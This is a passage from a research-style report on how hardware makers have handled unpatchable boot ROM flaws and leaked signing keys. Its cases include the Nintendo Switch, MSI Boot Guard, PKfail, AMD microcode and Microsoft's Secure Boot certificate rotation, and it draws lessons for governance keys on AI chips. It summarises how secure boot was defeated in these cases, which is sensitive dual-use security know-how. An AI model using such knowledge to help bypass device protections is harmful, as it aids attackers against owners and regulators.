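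A manufacturer can sometimes block access to the flaw instead. Cisco (2018) did this for some Webex video-conferencing equipment that used the Tegra X1. Its update permanently disabled the chip's recovery mode, which stays disabled even if a customer reinstalls older software. Cisco doesn't explain the method, but burning a fuse would produce that result. The flawed code is still in the ROM, but the published attack can no longer reach it. This was possible because the equipment could work without recovery mode, though disabling it presumably left one less way to repair a broken unit.

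Some chips can correct parts of their boot ROM with patches held in fuses. Switchbrew's *Fuses*, documentation by volunteers who study the Nintendo Switch, explains that the Tegra X1's ROM reads the patch fuses at start-up and loads their contents into a special circuit. When the processor later fetches certain ROM instructions, the circuit returns replacements, leaving the ROM itself unchanged. Patches use up fuse space and can't correct code that runs before the circuit is ready.

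Nintendo seems to have used this method within months. In July 2018, Engadget's *Nintendo reportedly closes 'unpatchable' flaw in new Switch units* (2018) reported a hacker's finding that some new consoles resisted the exploit, probably because of updated ROM patches. The article doesn't quote either company confirming this. Switchbrew has since recorded two batches of patched consoles with the original chip design. The first batch also has a changed fuse setting that makes recovery mode use a different USB controller, which may be part of the fix.

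Later consoles use ROM patches too. Switchbrew lists at least nine for the redesigned chip, code-named Mariko. One works around a programming mistake in the ROM. Another makes up for a security fuse that the factory failed to burn on some units. Others strengthen the recovery mode, apparently against fault injection.

None of this helped people who already had a Switch. HotHardware cites a forum post saying that the factory blocks further writing to the patch fuses before a console ships. TechRadar's *Nintendo Switch hardware patch reportedly found in brand new units* put the number of consoles left with the flaw at nearly 20 million. Its suggestion that consoles running version 5 of Nintendo's software were safe seems to confuse the ROM flaw with a separate software bug that version 5 fixed.

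A chip maker could leave the patch fuses writable and let signed firmware burn corrections years later. But anyone who can write a ROM patch can also remove the signature check, so the patch fuses would become another root of trust to protect. A Cisco case from the following year involves a similar risk. Cisco had built part of its secure boot hardware around an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured (Cisco, 2019). An attacker with high privileges on the device's operating system could load a modified design, which might defeat secure boot or leave the device unusable. The attack was possible because the FPGA was rewritable, but this also allowed Cisco to promise a software fix.

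A recall is the only complete remedy for a sold chip whose flaw nobody can patch or isolate. Hatleback and colleagues wrote in 2019 that replacing the device was the only sure protection against the Apple flaw. SentinelOne, a security company, thought a recall extremely unlikely because it would cost Apple far more than it was worth, and Apple left customers to replace their own devices.

| Remedy | Does it help chips already sold? | What it depends on |
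|---|---|---|
| Later software that limits the damage | Partly | The owner installs it, and the attacker hasn't already taken the secrets |
| Permanently closing the entrance to the flaw | Yes | The device can do without that feature, and the owner installs the update |
| ROM patches in fuses | Only if the factory left the patch fuses writable | Enough spare fuses, and a flaw outside the code that loads the patches |
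| Corrected silicon | No | A new production run |
| Recall | Yes, by replacing them | The maker pays, and the owner hands the chips back |

### When the attacker owns the chip

Exploiting the Apple and Tegra flaws requires connecting a cable to the device, and Intel says exploiting its own flaw requires physical access and specialised hardware. This protects most phone users well, since a stranger on the internet can't exploit the ROM. Even a thief with a phone affected by the 2019 flaw can't read data protected by the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, without the owner's passcode or fingerprint. Mascellino sees the 2026 flaw mainly as a risk for seized, stolen or unattended devices.

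Toradex, a maker of computer modules, said in *Information about NVIDIA® Tegra USB Recovery Mode Vulnerability* (2018) that it planned no action. Its reasons were that the flaw couldn't be exploited remotely and mattered only to customers who used secure boot.

A governance key is meant to restrain the chip's owner, who can open the server, attach equipment and restart the machine at will, with as much time as they need. Hatleback and colleagues note generally that physical access can defeat software-based access controls, which is a minor caveat for a phone but the main threat to a licensing scheme.

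The Switch is a closer precedent for governed AI chips than the iPhone thief, because Nintendo used secure boot partly to control what its own customers could run. Once patched consoles appeared, HotHardware told readers who wanted to modify a Switch to buy a used one, and the hacker quoted by Engadget advised against installing updates. If a governed accelerator had a flawed boot ROM, buyers who wanted to avoid licences might seek out older units.

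Such a buyer would care little whether the exploit survived a restart, because the owner of a server can repeat it each time the machine starts. Lasting changes would matter more to a thief who has a phone only briefly. Restarting a phone undoes the changes made with the 2019 Apple exploit, but Sims and MacRumors say that some changes made with the 2026 exploit survive.

The work could still limit how many chips an owner frees. If each chip took a specialist one hour, 10,000 chips would take one specialist about five working years, and longer if restarts undid the work. Some flaws are much harder to exploit than others. Sims says a recent boot ROM exploit for Microsoft's Xbox One console, which required interfering with the chip's voltage, was far harder to achieve than the iPhone exploits.

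A flaw that requires physical access to exploit on a phone may not take hours of manual work to exploit in a data centre, so a regulator shouldn't count on that effort. Hopper GPUs receive part of their start-up firmware in a message from the host computer's driver. If boot ROM code mishandled data that the host could send, an owner might exploit the flaw on thousands of GPUs with software alone. This flaw is hypothetical.

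### Smaller and more open boot ROMs

Chip designers respond mainly by putting less in the ROM. OpenTitan's ROM loads the root keys, checks a hash covering all the key slots before it uses any of them, and verifies a signed extension called ROM_EXT, which does further work such as locking the fuses. If ROM_EXT has a flaw, the manufacturer can replace it and use anti-rollback to block the old version.

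The ROM still has to read the revocation bits and check the extension's signature. A flaw in either step would be as permanent as Apple's, although a shorter program has fewer places for mistakes and less code to review.

Which features a boot ROM leaves out may matter as much as its size. The Apple and Tegra flaws all involved USB data that the ROM handled in a recovery or update mode, which has to accept outside data before it can check a signature. A ROM with no USB mode would have avoided these flaws, but its maker would need another way to recover devices, such as a second copy of the firmware. A device with both copies damaged might be beyond repair.

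Publishing the code lets outsiders find mistakes before a chip maker builds them into chips. Apple doesn't publish its boot ROM, and researchers still found both flaws, but only after it had sold the phones. Caliptra's ROM code is public, yet it still had the update-path flaw recorded in 2026. A company still designing its chip can adopt a corrected ROM, but one that has already made chips with the faulty ROM has only the remedies above.

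Formal verification goes further than review. Engineers specify exactly what the code should do, then use software to prove mathematically that it does so for every possible input. Trying to prove that the ROM never misuses memory should have exposed the errors behind the Tegra flaw and the 2019 Apple flaw. It might have missed the 2026 flaw, because a proof about code usually assumes that the hardware follows its specification, and here the USB controller apparently didn't. Formal verification also wouldn't stop an attack like the one on the Xbox One, which makes the chip deviate from its code.

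It is too early to tell how many flaws these methods have prevented. Caliptra's first version dates from 2024, whereas attackers had years to study Apple's and NVIDIA's ROMs before flaws in them became public.

Designers can also avoid relying on a single boot ROM. Apple's Secure Enclave, for example, was left intact by both Apple flaws, although Paradigm Shift warned that control of the main boot ROM makes the Enclave easier to attack. The external security chip on the H100 NVL is another example, though it is more exposed. Petrie's 2025 design uses thousands of small security blocks, so bypassing the boot ROM wouldn't by itself supply a valid licence. But like a ROM, the blocks can't be changed, and a mistake in their shared design would be repeated in every one.

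## What have vendors done when a hardware-anchored signing key leaked?

In the cases that became public, manufacturers fixed what they could rewrite and left the fused keys in place. None of the vendors below has reported cancelling a leaked root key in fuses and moving its devices to a spare key. Most of the evidence comes from PCs, because researchers can download PC firmware and search it for keys known to have leaked.

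### MSI and Intel Boot Guard

Intel Boot Guard is a form of secure boot for PCs with Intel processors. The PC maker supplies the root key. Binarly's *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023), by a company that specialises in firmware security, describes the chain:

1. Fuses in the chipset hold a hash of the PC maker's root public key.

2. The root key signs a small file called the key manifest, which contains a hash of a second public key.

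3. The second key signs the boot policy manifest, which contains a hash of the first block of firmware.

4. The machine runs that block only if every check succeeds.

In spring 2023 a ransomware group called Money Message broke into MSI, a Taiwanese maker of laptops and motherboards, and published 1.5 terabytes of its data. In *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management*, Matrosov and Pagani (2025) counted four Boot Guard private keys that affected 116 MSI devices and 27 firmware image signing keys that affected 57 products. Binarly's 2023 post gives 166 products for the Boot Guard keys, but this is probably a slip, since Dark Reading's *Leak of Intel Boot Guard Keys Could Have Security Repercussions for Years* and Binarly's later count both give 116. These figures count models, so the number of computers must be far higher.

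The archive held the private keys for both manifests. If only the second key had leaked, MSI could have signed a new key manifest that named a replacement, although the chipset would also have had to reject the old manifest. Because the root key is public, an attacker can sign a key manifest too.

MSI urged customers to take firmware only from its official website, according to Help Net Security's *MSI's firmware, Intel Boot Guard private keys leaked*. This advice helps users avoid installing a fake update by mistake, but it does nothing against an attacker who can already write to the machine's flash memory. Binarly compared the firmware on MSI's website with earlier releases and concluded that the intruders had not planted malicious code in it.

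Intel told BleepingComputer that system manufacturers generate these keys and that the keys "are not Intel signing keys". By that account MSI was responsible for them, but it could not change the fuses in machines it had sold. Binarly wrote that revoking such keys can take years or be "impossible by design". Unless MSI has a remedy it hasn't announced, the affected models will accept firmware signed with the leaked keys for as long as they run.

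Petrie suggested dividing batches of AI chips among several keys. MSI had divided its products among four Boot Guard keys, an average of 29 models per key, but this did not contain the damage because one intrusion took all four.

### Leaks that reached other companies' products

In October 2022, before the MSI leak, someone posted six gigabytes of firmware source code for Intel's Alder Lake processors publicly on GitHub. The material came from LCFC, a manufacturer of Lenovo laptops, and Matrosov and Pagani say it remains unclear whether the person posted it by mistake or meant harm. It included five Boot Guard private keys and one key for Intel's sensor firmware, which together affected 47 products from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel.

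Binarly was surprised to find Intel and Supermicro devices using the same leaked key, since each manufacturer is supposed to have its own. It guessed that Intel might be generating keys for manufacturers, which is hard to reconcile with Intel's statement. In *Dissecting Intel's Explanation of Key Usage in Integrated Firmware Images*, Binarly asked why Intel's servers would use a key in production if it was only sample code.

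The MSI archive also contained a shared Intel platform key that can sign parts of the firmware and authorise privileged debugging of the hardware. Binarly found it on devices from HP, Lenovo and three smaller makers, and Matrosov and Pagani later put the total at 14 devices. Binarly thinks the key may be left over from pre-production work. Either way, the theft from MSI exposed HP and Lenovo customers, and neither company could have prevented this by guarding its own keys better.

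Clevo, another Taiwanese company, builds laptops that other brands sell under their own names. It leaked its own Boot Guard private keys by releasing a firmware update package that contained them, some in unencrypted files. Like MSI, Clevo had keys for both manifests, and it shipped both in the same program. A two-layer design protects the root key only if that key stays offline, so Clevo gave up that protection when it put the key in the program.

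Binarly (2025) learned of the leak in March 2025, searched its firmware collection and found 15 images that relied on the leaked keys. Matrosov and Pagani attribute all 15 to Gigabyte devices, but the full list in Binarly's *Boot Guard cannot be trusted on multiple Clevo-based devices* has 12 for Gigabyte laptops, one for an XPG laptop and two with only a generic name. Some models appear twice, so the images cover fewer than 15 models. Other brands may also be affected, because Binarly could search only the firmware it had collected.

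Seven months later, CERT/CC's *Clevo UEFI firmware embedded BootGuard keys compromising Clevo's implementation of BootGuard* (2025) reported that Clevo had apparently withdrawn the package but had not announced a public remedy. Withdrawing the package doesn't remove the copies people had already downloaded. CERT/CC had contacted 25 organisations and still listed 18 of them, including Clevo and Gigabyte, as "unknown", meaning that nobody had established whether their products were affected. It advised owners to check whether they had affected firmware, watch for unauthorised changes and install updates only from trusted sources.

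Matrosov and Pagani scanned their collection for every leaked Boot Guard key to measure how long these leaks last. The share of firmware using a leaked key peaked around 2023, after the LCFC and MSI leaks. Some firmware released in 2025 still used one, even excluding Clevo's. They explain that the hash in the fuses "cannot be easily updated", so a manufacturer fixing an ordinary bug on an affected machine has to sign the fix with a key that criminals also hold.

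### Sony's PlayStation 3

The PlayStation 3 ran only software that Sony had signed. In December 2010, a group called fail0verflow announced at a hacker conference in Berlin that anyone could calculate Sony's private keys from signatures it had already published. The signature scheme needs a fresh random number for every signature, but Sony's signing process reused the same one. Keeping the keys in a hardware security module would not have helped if the module had run the same faulty process.

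Days later the American hacker George Hotz published a key for one of the first pieces of code the console loads. Sony sued him and settled within months. It also released system updates that used new keys for later software. The early loader was harder to fix because the factory had encrypted it separately for each console. Sony changed it in consoles made afterwards but didn't replace it on those already sold. Many owners of older consoles wanted to run their own software, which the lock was partly meant to prevent, and they still had a way in.

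### PKfail: a test key in hundreds of products

In 2024, Binarly used the name PKfail for a mistake with the Platform Key, the master key of UEFI Secure Boot. Secure Boot runs after Boot Guard and checks the operating system's boot loader. Whoever holds the Platform Key controls the lists of software a PC may start.

Companies that write PC firmware include a Platform Key for testing, and each PC maker is meant to replace it with its own before selling the machine. Binarly's *PKfail* reports that many did not. Some of the test keys were labeled "DO NOT TRUST". The private half of one of them became public in 2023, when files leaked from the manufacturer AAEON. Anyone who had it could bypass Secure Boot on every machine that still used the key.

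Security Boulevard's *PKfail* (2024) gives a total of 813 affected products, while Candid.Technology gives almost 900 devices and 22 different untrusted keys. The earliest affected firmware dated from May 2012 and the latest from June 2024. Binarly then offered a free website where anyone could upload firmware for testing. By September 2024, Binarly (2024) had found untrusted keys in 791 of 10,095 images, from products that included medical devices, cash machines and voting machines. Binarly reports this as 8.5%, but it seems to have divided by the 9,304 images without untrusted keys. Dividing by all uploads gives 7.8%. Neither percentage is an estimate of the share of computers affected, because people chose what to upload.

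A manufacturer can replace the Platform Key on a machine already sold because, unlike a Boot Guard hash, it is stored in rewritable flash memory. Replacing it isn't enough, because a thief could have added an entry to the lists the key controls, and that entry would remain. Binarly therefore advises treating affected devices as compromised and checking those lists. The same would apply to an AI chip whose stolen root key had approved other keys.

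Many of the affected vendors published advisories. Matrosov and Pagani found that the share of affected firmware fell sharply after the disclosure, and by May 2025 they had found no affected device released that year. This is good evidence that manufacturers stopped shipping test keys, but weaker evidence about machines already in use, because a machine keeps the old key until its owner installs the update.

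The PKfail investigation also led Binarly to a key labelled "RD1 BMC Test Key - DO NOT TRUST", which signs the bootloader on some Supermicro servers. The bootloader runs on the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators run the server remotely. Matrosov and Pagani think the controller's fuses may hold the public half of the key. Supermicro rejected the report, saying that the key hadn't leaked and that it protected the key as carefully as a production one. The researchers accept that the key hadn't leaked, but not that it was protected as carefully, because the production certificate was valid for a shorter time and appeared to come from a hardware security module. Months later, the newest firmware still used the test key. If the public half is in the fuses, Supermicro would need a spare slot to change the key.

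### NVIDIA's stolen Windows certificates

In early 2022 an extortion group called Lapsus$ stole a large collection of NVIDIA's files and published some of them, including two code-signing certificates with their private keys. Windows uses such certificates to check whether a driver, the software that controls a piece of hardware, comes from a known company. GPUs check their firmware against a different NVIDIA key, so the leak shows how Microsoft and NVIDIA handled a compromised key but not how secure the keys fused into GPUs are.

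Both leaked certificates had expired, one in 2014 and the other in 2018, according to NVIDIA's *Security Notice* (2022). Expiry didn't fully prevent misuse, because Microsoft lets Windows run drivers signed with certain certificates issued before 29 July 2015 so that old hardware keeps working. Vumetric's *Leaked stolen Nvidia key can sign Windows malware* (2022) reported that the certificate that expired in 2014 qualified for this exception, and that at least two programs NVIDIA hadn't written were already signed with it. Vumetric excluded the other certificate for expiring after the cut-off. But the rule depends on the date of issue, and NVIDIA lists that certificate as valid from 27 July 2015, two days before the cut-off, so it may also have qualified.

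NVIDIA warned customers that criminals might use the certificates to make malware look genuine. Revoking them was up to others, and Tyson's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware* pointed out that doing so could have stopped some older, legitimate NVIDIA drivers from working. A month later, Microsoft vice-president David Weston described this dilemma in TechRepublic's *How Microsoft blocks vulnerable and malicious drivers in Defender* (2022). Without naming NVIDIA, he said that if Microsoft revoked a certificate that had leaked from "a giant vendor", "everyone's devices may stop working".

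Microsoft's alternative is a blocklist of individual drivers. Before adding a driver, Microsoft considers how many devices would stop working and whether the vendor has a fix. The list can block a malicious driver without affecting genuine ones signed with the same key. But someone has to find each malicious driver first, and a thief can sign another with the stolen key. In 2022 the list was on by default only on some PCs. Microsoft also warns in *The vulnerable driver blocklist after the October 2022 preview release* (2022) that blocking a driver can make hardware malfunction or, rarely, crash Windows, and that the list may miss some vulnerable drivers.

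A chip maker that revoked a key would face the same trade-off. Microsoft could reach a compromise because Windows has room for a long list and a network connection to update it, whereas a boot ROM with a few hundred fuses has neither.

### AMD's repaired signature check

AMD's case differs from the others because its private key never leaked. Instead, its processors had a flaw in how they checked signatures on microcode, the low-level code that determines how a processor carries out some instructions.

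The processors identify AMD's public key by its hash, as other chips do. But AMD calculated the hash with CMAC, a function meant for authenticating messages between parties who share a secret key. Anyone who knows the secret key can construct a different input with the same hash. Every processor has to contain the secret key, so extracting it from one would expose all the others that use it. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) quotes researchers at Google who found that AMD had used an example key printed in a public standard, from its first Zen processors until at least the fourth generation. The researchers produced substitute public keys that the processors accepted as AMD's. A chip that stores a hash in place of a public key is therefore only as secure as the hash function, however well the manufacturer guards the private key.

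Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) lists processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5 as affected, which covers AMD's server chips from 2017 onwards. An attacker needs administrator access, which cloud providers have on their own servers. The flaw therefore mattered most to customers who relied on AMD's confidential computing to keep their cloud provider out of their data.

Google told AMD about the flaw in September 2024, and AMD began releasing fixes to computer makers in December. Google kept the flaw secret until 3 February 2025, but it became known in January when the PC maker ASUS mentioned the fix in its release notes. According to a notice from the server maker MiTAC (*Security Center*, 2025), AMD had received no reports of real attacks by June 2025.

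AMD places the flaw in the processor's ROM, in the code that loads microcode patches. Faulty ROM code usually can't be repaired on chips already sold, as the Apple and Tegra flaws showed. Three features of AMD's design made this one different:

- AMD can change the loader's behaviour. Its update replaces the checking routine with one that uses a secure hash function, although the original code remains in the ROM.

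- A separate security processor inside the chip makes sure that the new routine is in place before the main processor cores can try to load a forged patch. The repair would have been much weaker if the attacker could have acted first.

- AMD still had sole control of its private key. Once the check worked properly, it could again tell AMD's patches from forgeries. If the private key had leaked, a perfect signature check would have accepted the thief's patches as well.

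The repair reaches a machine only when its manufacturer issues new start-up firmware and the owner installs it. The developers of Ubuntu, a version of Linux, say that an operating-system update alone can't complete the fix. A machine with the old firmware can't verify microcode in the new format, so it can't load newer microcode from its operating system, including fixes for unrelated flaws. AMD provides a last compatible version, from October 2025, so that these machines keep the protection they already had.

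Owners might also want to undo the fix. When the update first appeared, someone on the mailing list Solar Designer was replying to asked whether an attacker could get around it by reinstalling older software. Tavis Ormandy, one of the Google researchers, answered that he wasn't sure yet. For confidential computing, AMD relies on attestation, which lets a customer check in the processor's signed report that the fix is active. The owner may be able to run the old firmware, but the customer can then refuse to send data.

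### Which responses reached products already sold?

| Case | What leaked or failed | Where the device keeps its reference | Known reach | Result for products already sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD microcode, 2025 | The signature check, not the private key | ROM, with a checking routine that updates can replace | Zen 1 to Zen 5 processors | Blocked by update, if the owner installs it |
| PKfail, 2024 | Private half of a test Platform Key | Rewritable flash memory | 813 products, or almost 900 devices | Blocked by update, if the owner installs it |
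| NVIDIA certificates, 2022 | Two expired certificates and their private keys | Windows's rules for drivers | Windows PCs that accept old certificates | Blocklisted, one driver at a time |
| PlayStation 3, 2010 | Private keys calculated from signatures | Loader installed at the factory | Consoles sold until Sony changed the loader | Later software got new keys by update; the loader changed only in new consoles |
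| LCFC, 2022 | Five Boot Guard keys and a sensor firmware key | Fuses, for the Boot Guard keys | 47 products | No replacement of the fused keys reported |
| MSI, 2023 | Four Boot Guard keys, plus other signing keys | Fuses, for the Boot Guard keys | 116 devices for the Boot Guard keys | No replacement of the fused keys reported |
| Clevo, 2025 | Boot Guard keys for both manifests | Fuses | At least 15 firmware images | Package withdrawn; no public remedy |

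Where the reference for checking signatures is stored predicts whether a leak gets fixed better than the leak's severity does. The PKfail key was public and affected hundreds of products across many brands, yet manufacturers could replace it. Clevo's leak affected far fewer known products, but their owners received no fix.

These cases don't show whether spare key slots work. Binarly doesn't say in its reports on the Boot Guard leaks whether the chipset has a slot for a second root key. The Platform Key needed no spare slot because it was rewritable, and AMD had no compromised private key to cancel. The people who provisioned and stored the keys made elementary mistakes. They shipped private keys to customers, kept them where one intruder could take them all, and left test keys in finished products. Spare slots would have helped only if somebody had kept the spare private keys elsewhere.

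The sample is also biased, because a successful replacement attracts no attention. If a chip maker discovers that a key has leaked, signs its next release with a spare and burns the revocation fuse, its customers see an ordinary update. Binarly can tell which key signed a published firmware file, so it might notice the change, but it couldn't see the fuses or learn the reason. Cloud companies that design their own chips needn't publish firmware at all. There may have been many quiet rotations, and also leaks that nobody has announced.

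## How did the PC industry replace and revoke boot certificates on machines already sold?

Microsoft and the PC makers have been replacing boot certificates on machines already sold by sending signed updates to lists in flash memory. These lists are rewritable, like the Platform Key in the PKfail case, so the machines need no spare key slots. The work involves more than one billion devices, according to Cybersecurity Dive. It began in 2024 and was still going on in September 2026. Withdrawing trust from the old boot software has been even slower, because a PC won't start if it rejects a program it needs at start-up.

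### Who may change the lists

The Platform Key is one of four records that UEFI Secure Boot uses to decide which boot loaders a PC may start. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* (2025) and the documentation of fwupd, a program that installs firmware updates on Linux, describe them as follows:

| Record | What it holds | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Platform Key (PK) | One certificate | The PC maker |
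| Key Exchange Key list (KEK) | Certificates of Microsoft and the PC maker | The PC maker, by signing with the Platform Key |
| Allowed list (db) | Certificates and hashes of software that may run | Anyone whose key is in the KEK list |
| Forbidden list (dbx) | Certificates and hashes of software that may not run | Anyone whose key is in the KEK list, though the updates come from Microsoft |

The firmware runs a boot program only if the allowed list covers it and the forbidden list doesn't. Microsoft can therefore block one faulty program without revoking the certificate used to sign it. Most PC makers install Microsoft's certificates at the factory. According to *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot*, a report by the security company ESET, this lets Microsoft effectively decide what may run at start-up on most PCs.

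A PC's owner can undo or bypass these certificate changes. According to fwupd's *UEFI Secure Boot Certificates*, the firmware settings have options to turn Secure Boot off and to reset its keys to their factory state. This control is reasonable for a feature that protects owners from malware, but a regulator's key would need a list that the owner can't reset.

### Replacing the 2011 certificates

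Every Windows PC with Secure Boot used to carry the same Microsoft certificates, issued in 2011 and due to expire in 2026. A Microsoft manager quoted by Cybersecurity Dive called the replacement, which no leak had prompted, standard industry practice.

| 2011 certificate | Expiry date in 2026 | What it signs | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Corporation KEK CA | 24 June | Changes to the allowed and forbidden lists | Microsoft Corporation KEK 2K CA 2023 |
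| Microsoft UEFI CA | 27 June | Other companies' boot loaders, and firmware on add-in cards | Microsoft UEFI CA 2023 for boot loaders, Microsoft Option ROM UEFI CA 2023 for cards |
| Microsoft Windows Production PCA | 19 October | The Windows boot loader | Windows UEFI CA 2023 |

Microsoft needed PC makers to help with some of these changes. Its 2011 key is in the KEK list, so one signed update can add the new certificates to the allowed list on any maker's PC. But a Lenovo laptop accepts a new entry in the KEK list only if Lenovo has signed it with its Platform Key, so each PC maker had to sign Microsoft's new key for its own machines. Some makers put the certificates in their own firmware updates, while others left delivery to Microsoft. If a maker had gone out of business or lost its Platform Key, nobody could sign the new entry for its PCs.

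The order of the changes matters too. In Microsoft's *Secure Boot Certificate updates*, each stage must succeed before the next begins, and the new boot loader comes last. If it came first, the firmware would have no certificate to verify it and would not run it. Returning to the old certificates causes the same problem. Fakti.bg's *Windows is moving to a new version of Secure Boot* warns that a PC already using the new boot loader will then fail to start.

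Ogbuanya announced the replacement in February 2024 in *Updating Microsoft Secure Boot keys* (2024). Microsoft updates a PC automatically only when reports from similar hardware show that the change works, according to its deployment guidance (Microsoft, 2026). It calls such PCs "high confidence" devices, and its log dates the first batch to 13 January 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). In June, the category grew to include the vast majority of supported consumer PCs that send Microsoft diagnostic data, according to *Microsoft released the Windows 11 Secure Boot update for all PCs* (Windows Latest, 2026).

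### How many machines have the new certificates?

Microsoft has not published how many PCs have installed the new certificates. On 24 June, the day the first certificate expired, Microsoft's *Best practices for deploying Secure Boot certificate updates* (2026) said only that "many" individuals and organisations had finished. The "high confidence" label describes which PCs may receive the update automatically, so it can't be used to count installations. Many PCs built since 2024 came with the new certificates, according to Microsoft's playbook for administrators. Centrum.cz's *Certifikáty oficiálně vyprší už v říjnu 2026*, a Czech news report, said that the Windows update of 8 September was still adding eligible machines.

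Help Net Security's *Microsoft begins Secure Boot certificate update for Windows devices* reported that PCs running old versions of Windows don't receive the new certificates unless the owner has joined Microsoft's extended update programme. In July 2026, IT Magazine's *Windows 10 läuft immer noch auf jedem sechsten PC* cited a count by the software company Lansweeper in which 16.9% of recorded Windows devices still ran Windows 10, whose ordinary support ended in October 2025. That share is only a rough guide to how many machines the rotation may miss, because some Windows 10 devices are in the extended programme.

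Other machines are up to date but can't accept the change. In *Watch out Windows users, a Secure Boot update has been blocked*, Collins (2026) reported in July that Microsoft was withholding the update from some older devices whose makers no longer supply firmware. On Microsoft's community forum, an administrator described machines that froze whenever they tried to install the certificates. One laptop needed 16.4 kilobytes of firmware storage for the new certificate but had only 8.6, according to its owner's Ubuntu forum post, *Update secure boot certificates doesn't work, because not enough efivarfs space*. fwupd's developers say that, in their testing, a shortage of space stops the update from installing but doesn't stop the PC from starting.

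BitLocker, the disk encryption built into Windows, caused some trouble because it can ask for a recovery key when the start-up configuration changes. Windows Latest's *Windows 11 Secure Boot update released to all, hours ahead of expiry* (2026) reports that a faulty HP firmware update earlier in the year made some PCs ask for that key repeatedly. Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about the Secure Boot update process* states that "the customer is ultimately responsible" for machines the automatic update misses.

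### Why the June expiry stopped nothing

Two of the three certificates expired in June, and Centrum.cz reported no mass failure. ESET explains that PC firmware ignores the expiry date when it checks a signature. Software signed with the certificate that expired on 27 June 2026 still starts on any PC that has the certificate in its allowed list, unless the forbidden list blocks it. Microsoft kept signing other companies' boot loaders with the old certificate until that date so they would run on PCs without the new one.

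Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) says a PC that missed the rotation still starts normally and receives ordinary Windows updates, but can't receive new boot loaders, additions to the forbidden list or fixes for flaws in the boot process. It will keep trusting every boot program it trusts now, including any later found to be dangerous.

According to fwupd's documentation, at least one large manufacturer planned to leave the expired 2011 certificate out of its new PCs. An older Linux installation disc signed only with that certificate may not start on them. A Linux boot loader signed only with the 2023 certificate won't start on an old PC that missed the update. Linux distributors therefore have to allow for both groups of machines.

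### Eleven forgotten boot loaders

In July 2026, ESET described eleven old boot loaders that could defeat Secure Boot on most PCs. All were shims, small programs that Microsoft signs so that Linux and repair tools can start on PCs that accept only Microsoft's signature. Each shim contains its vendor's certificate and uses it to check the next program, so a Linux distributor can update its other boot software without asking Microsoft to sign every release.

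Microsoft had signed these shims years earlier, and nobody had revoked them. Ars Technica's *Microsoft’s Secure Boot has been broken for a decade* (2026) dates at least one to 2013. They came from Linux distributions, PC diagnostic software and other tools, including exam software used in Finland. All were version 0.9 or older. Some of the programs they would load had flaws that had been public for years, and the shims themselves had a bug that could make them accept a revoked certificate. The shim project had fixed that bug almost ten years before, but the copies Microsoft had already signed still had it.

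Removing the affected products from a PC didn't protect it, because an attacker could bring a copy of the old shim. But the attacker needed administrator rights or control of the boot process, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-8863* (2026), a Spanish vulnerability record that rates the flaw 7.8 out of 10.

ESET reported the shims in February 2026 to CERT/CC, which coordinated the response. Microsoft added all eleven hashes to the forbidden list on 9 June, fifteen days before the certificate that signs changes to the list expired. PCs without the new certificates could presumably still install that update, but according to Microsoft they can't install later ones.

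More old shims probably remain. Volunteers have kept a public record of shims submitted for signing since 2017, but no such record exists for earlier ones, which is the main point of Help Net Security's *No one knows how many old shims can still bypass UEFI Secure*. Microsoft can't block a forgotten shim by its hash, and revoking the shared certificate would block good programs too.

### Blocking versions instead of files

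Microsoft originally dealt with a faulty boot program by adding its hash to the forbidden list. This works for a single file, but a flaw shared by many builds needs many entries because each build has a different hash. In 2020, researchers disclosed a flaw called BootHole in GRUB 2, the boot loader that most Linux distributions use. The response added 150 hashes and three certificates to the list. These took up 10 of the 32 kilobytes typically available, according to figures from Red Hat's boot loader team quoted by ESET. With earlier entries, the list could reach almost 15 kilobytes, leaving room for only one more event of that size.

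Version-based blocking takes much less space. It works like a chip's minimum security version number, except that the PC stores the minimum in rewritable memory. Shims have supported one such system, Secure Boot Advanced Targeting (SBAT), since version 15.3. Each boot program carries a signed generation number, and the PC stores a minimum for each component. Raising the minimum for GRUB blocks every build with a lower number, whoever compiled it. Windows gained a similar check for its own boot loader in April 2024.

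SBAT's weakness is that the shim enforces it, not the PC's firmware. Shims from before version 15.3 don't check the minimum, so an attacker who can install one can bypass SBAT. Red Hat's shim from the group of eleven was one of these, and it accepted GRUB builds that SBAT had already blocked. Microsoft therefore still has to list the old shims by hash. Caliptra avoids this weakness by doing the check in ROM.

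Unlike a blown fuse, an entry in a rewritable list can be undone. Microsoft has removed some hashes from the forbidden list it distributes, according to *LVFS Sponsorship Announcement*, a post about fwupd.

### Why revocations went out in stages

A revocation stops a PC from starting if it reaches the machine before the replacement software does. It can also disable recovery discs, backups and installation media that contain the old boot loader, and owners may not find out until they need them. After BootHole, Microsoft first offered the longer revocation list as an optional download and delayed automatic delivery while it tested compatibility. According to a Red Hat notice, fwupd looks for boot files the new list would block and refuses to install the update if it finds any.

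Microsoft moved even more slowly after criminals used BlackLotus, malware that runs before the operating system, to exploit a flaw in the Windows boot loader in 2023. Microsoft's *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* says fixing the flaw requires revoking boot loaders, which could cause problems on some machines. Microsoft's July 2024 updates included the protections but left them off by default.

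Administrators have to apply those protections in order, beginning with the 2023 certificate, according to the consultancy blog System Center Dudes. A PC with only that first step applied can run future boot loaders but is still open to BlackLotus, because an attacker can put back an old loader that is trusted through the 2011 certificate. The Vienna university TU Wien tells its staff that the flaw is closed only when the forbidden list blocks the old certificate. In July 2026, three years after the flaw became public, ESET wrote that Microsoft would add that certificate to the list "soon".

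The August 2024 Windows update showed why Microsoft was cautious. It raised the SBAT minimum to block Linux boot loaders with a GRUB flaw known since 2022. Microsoft meant to skip PCs that had both Windows and Linux installed, but its check missed some of them. On those PCs the shim's own generation number was below the new minimum, so it would not run. Windows still started, but Linux did not, and some Linux installation media failed too.

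Microsoft dropped the setting from its September update and released a full fix in May 2025, nine months after the failure. It doesn't appear to have said how many PCs were affected. Owners could fix their PCs sooner by turning Secure Boot off, deleting the new minimum from within Linux and turning Secure Boot on again. If the minimum had been stored in fuses, the old Linux boot loader would never have run on those PCs again.

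## Why did the web turn from revoking certificates to letting them expire?

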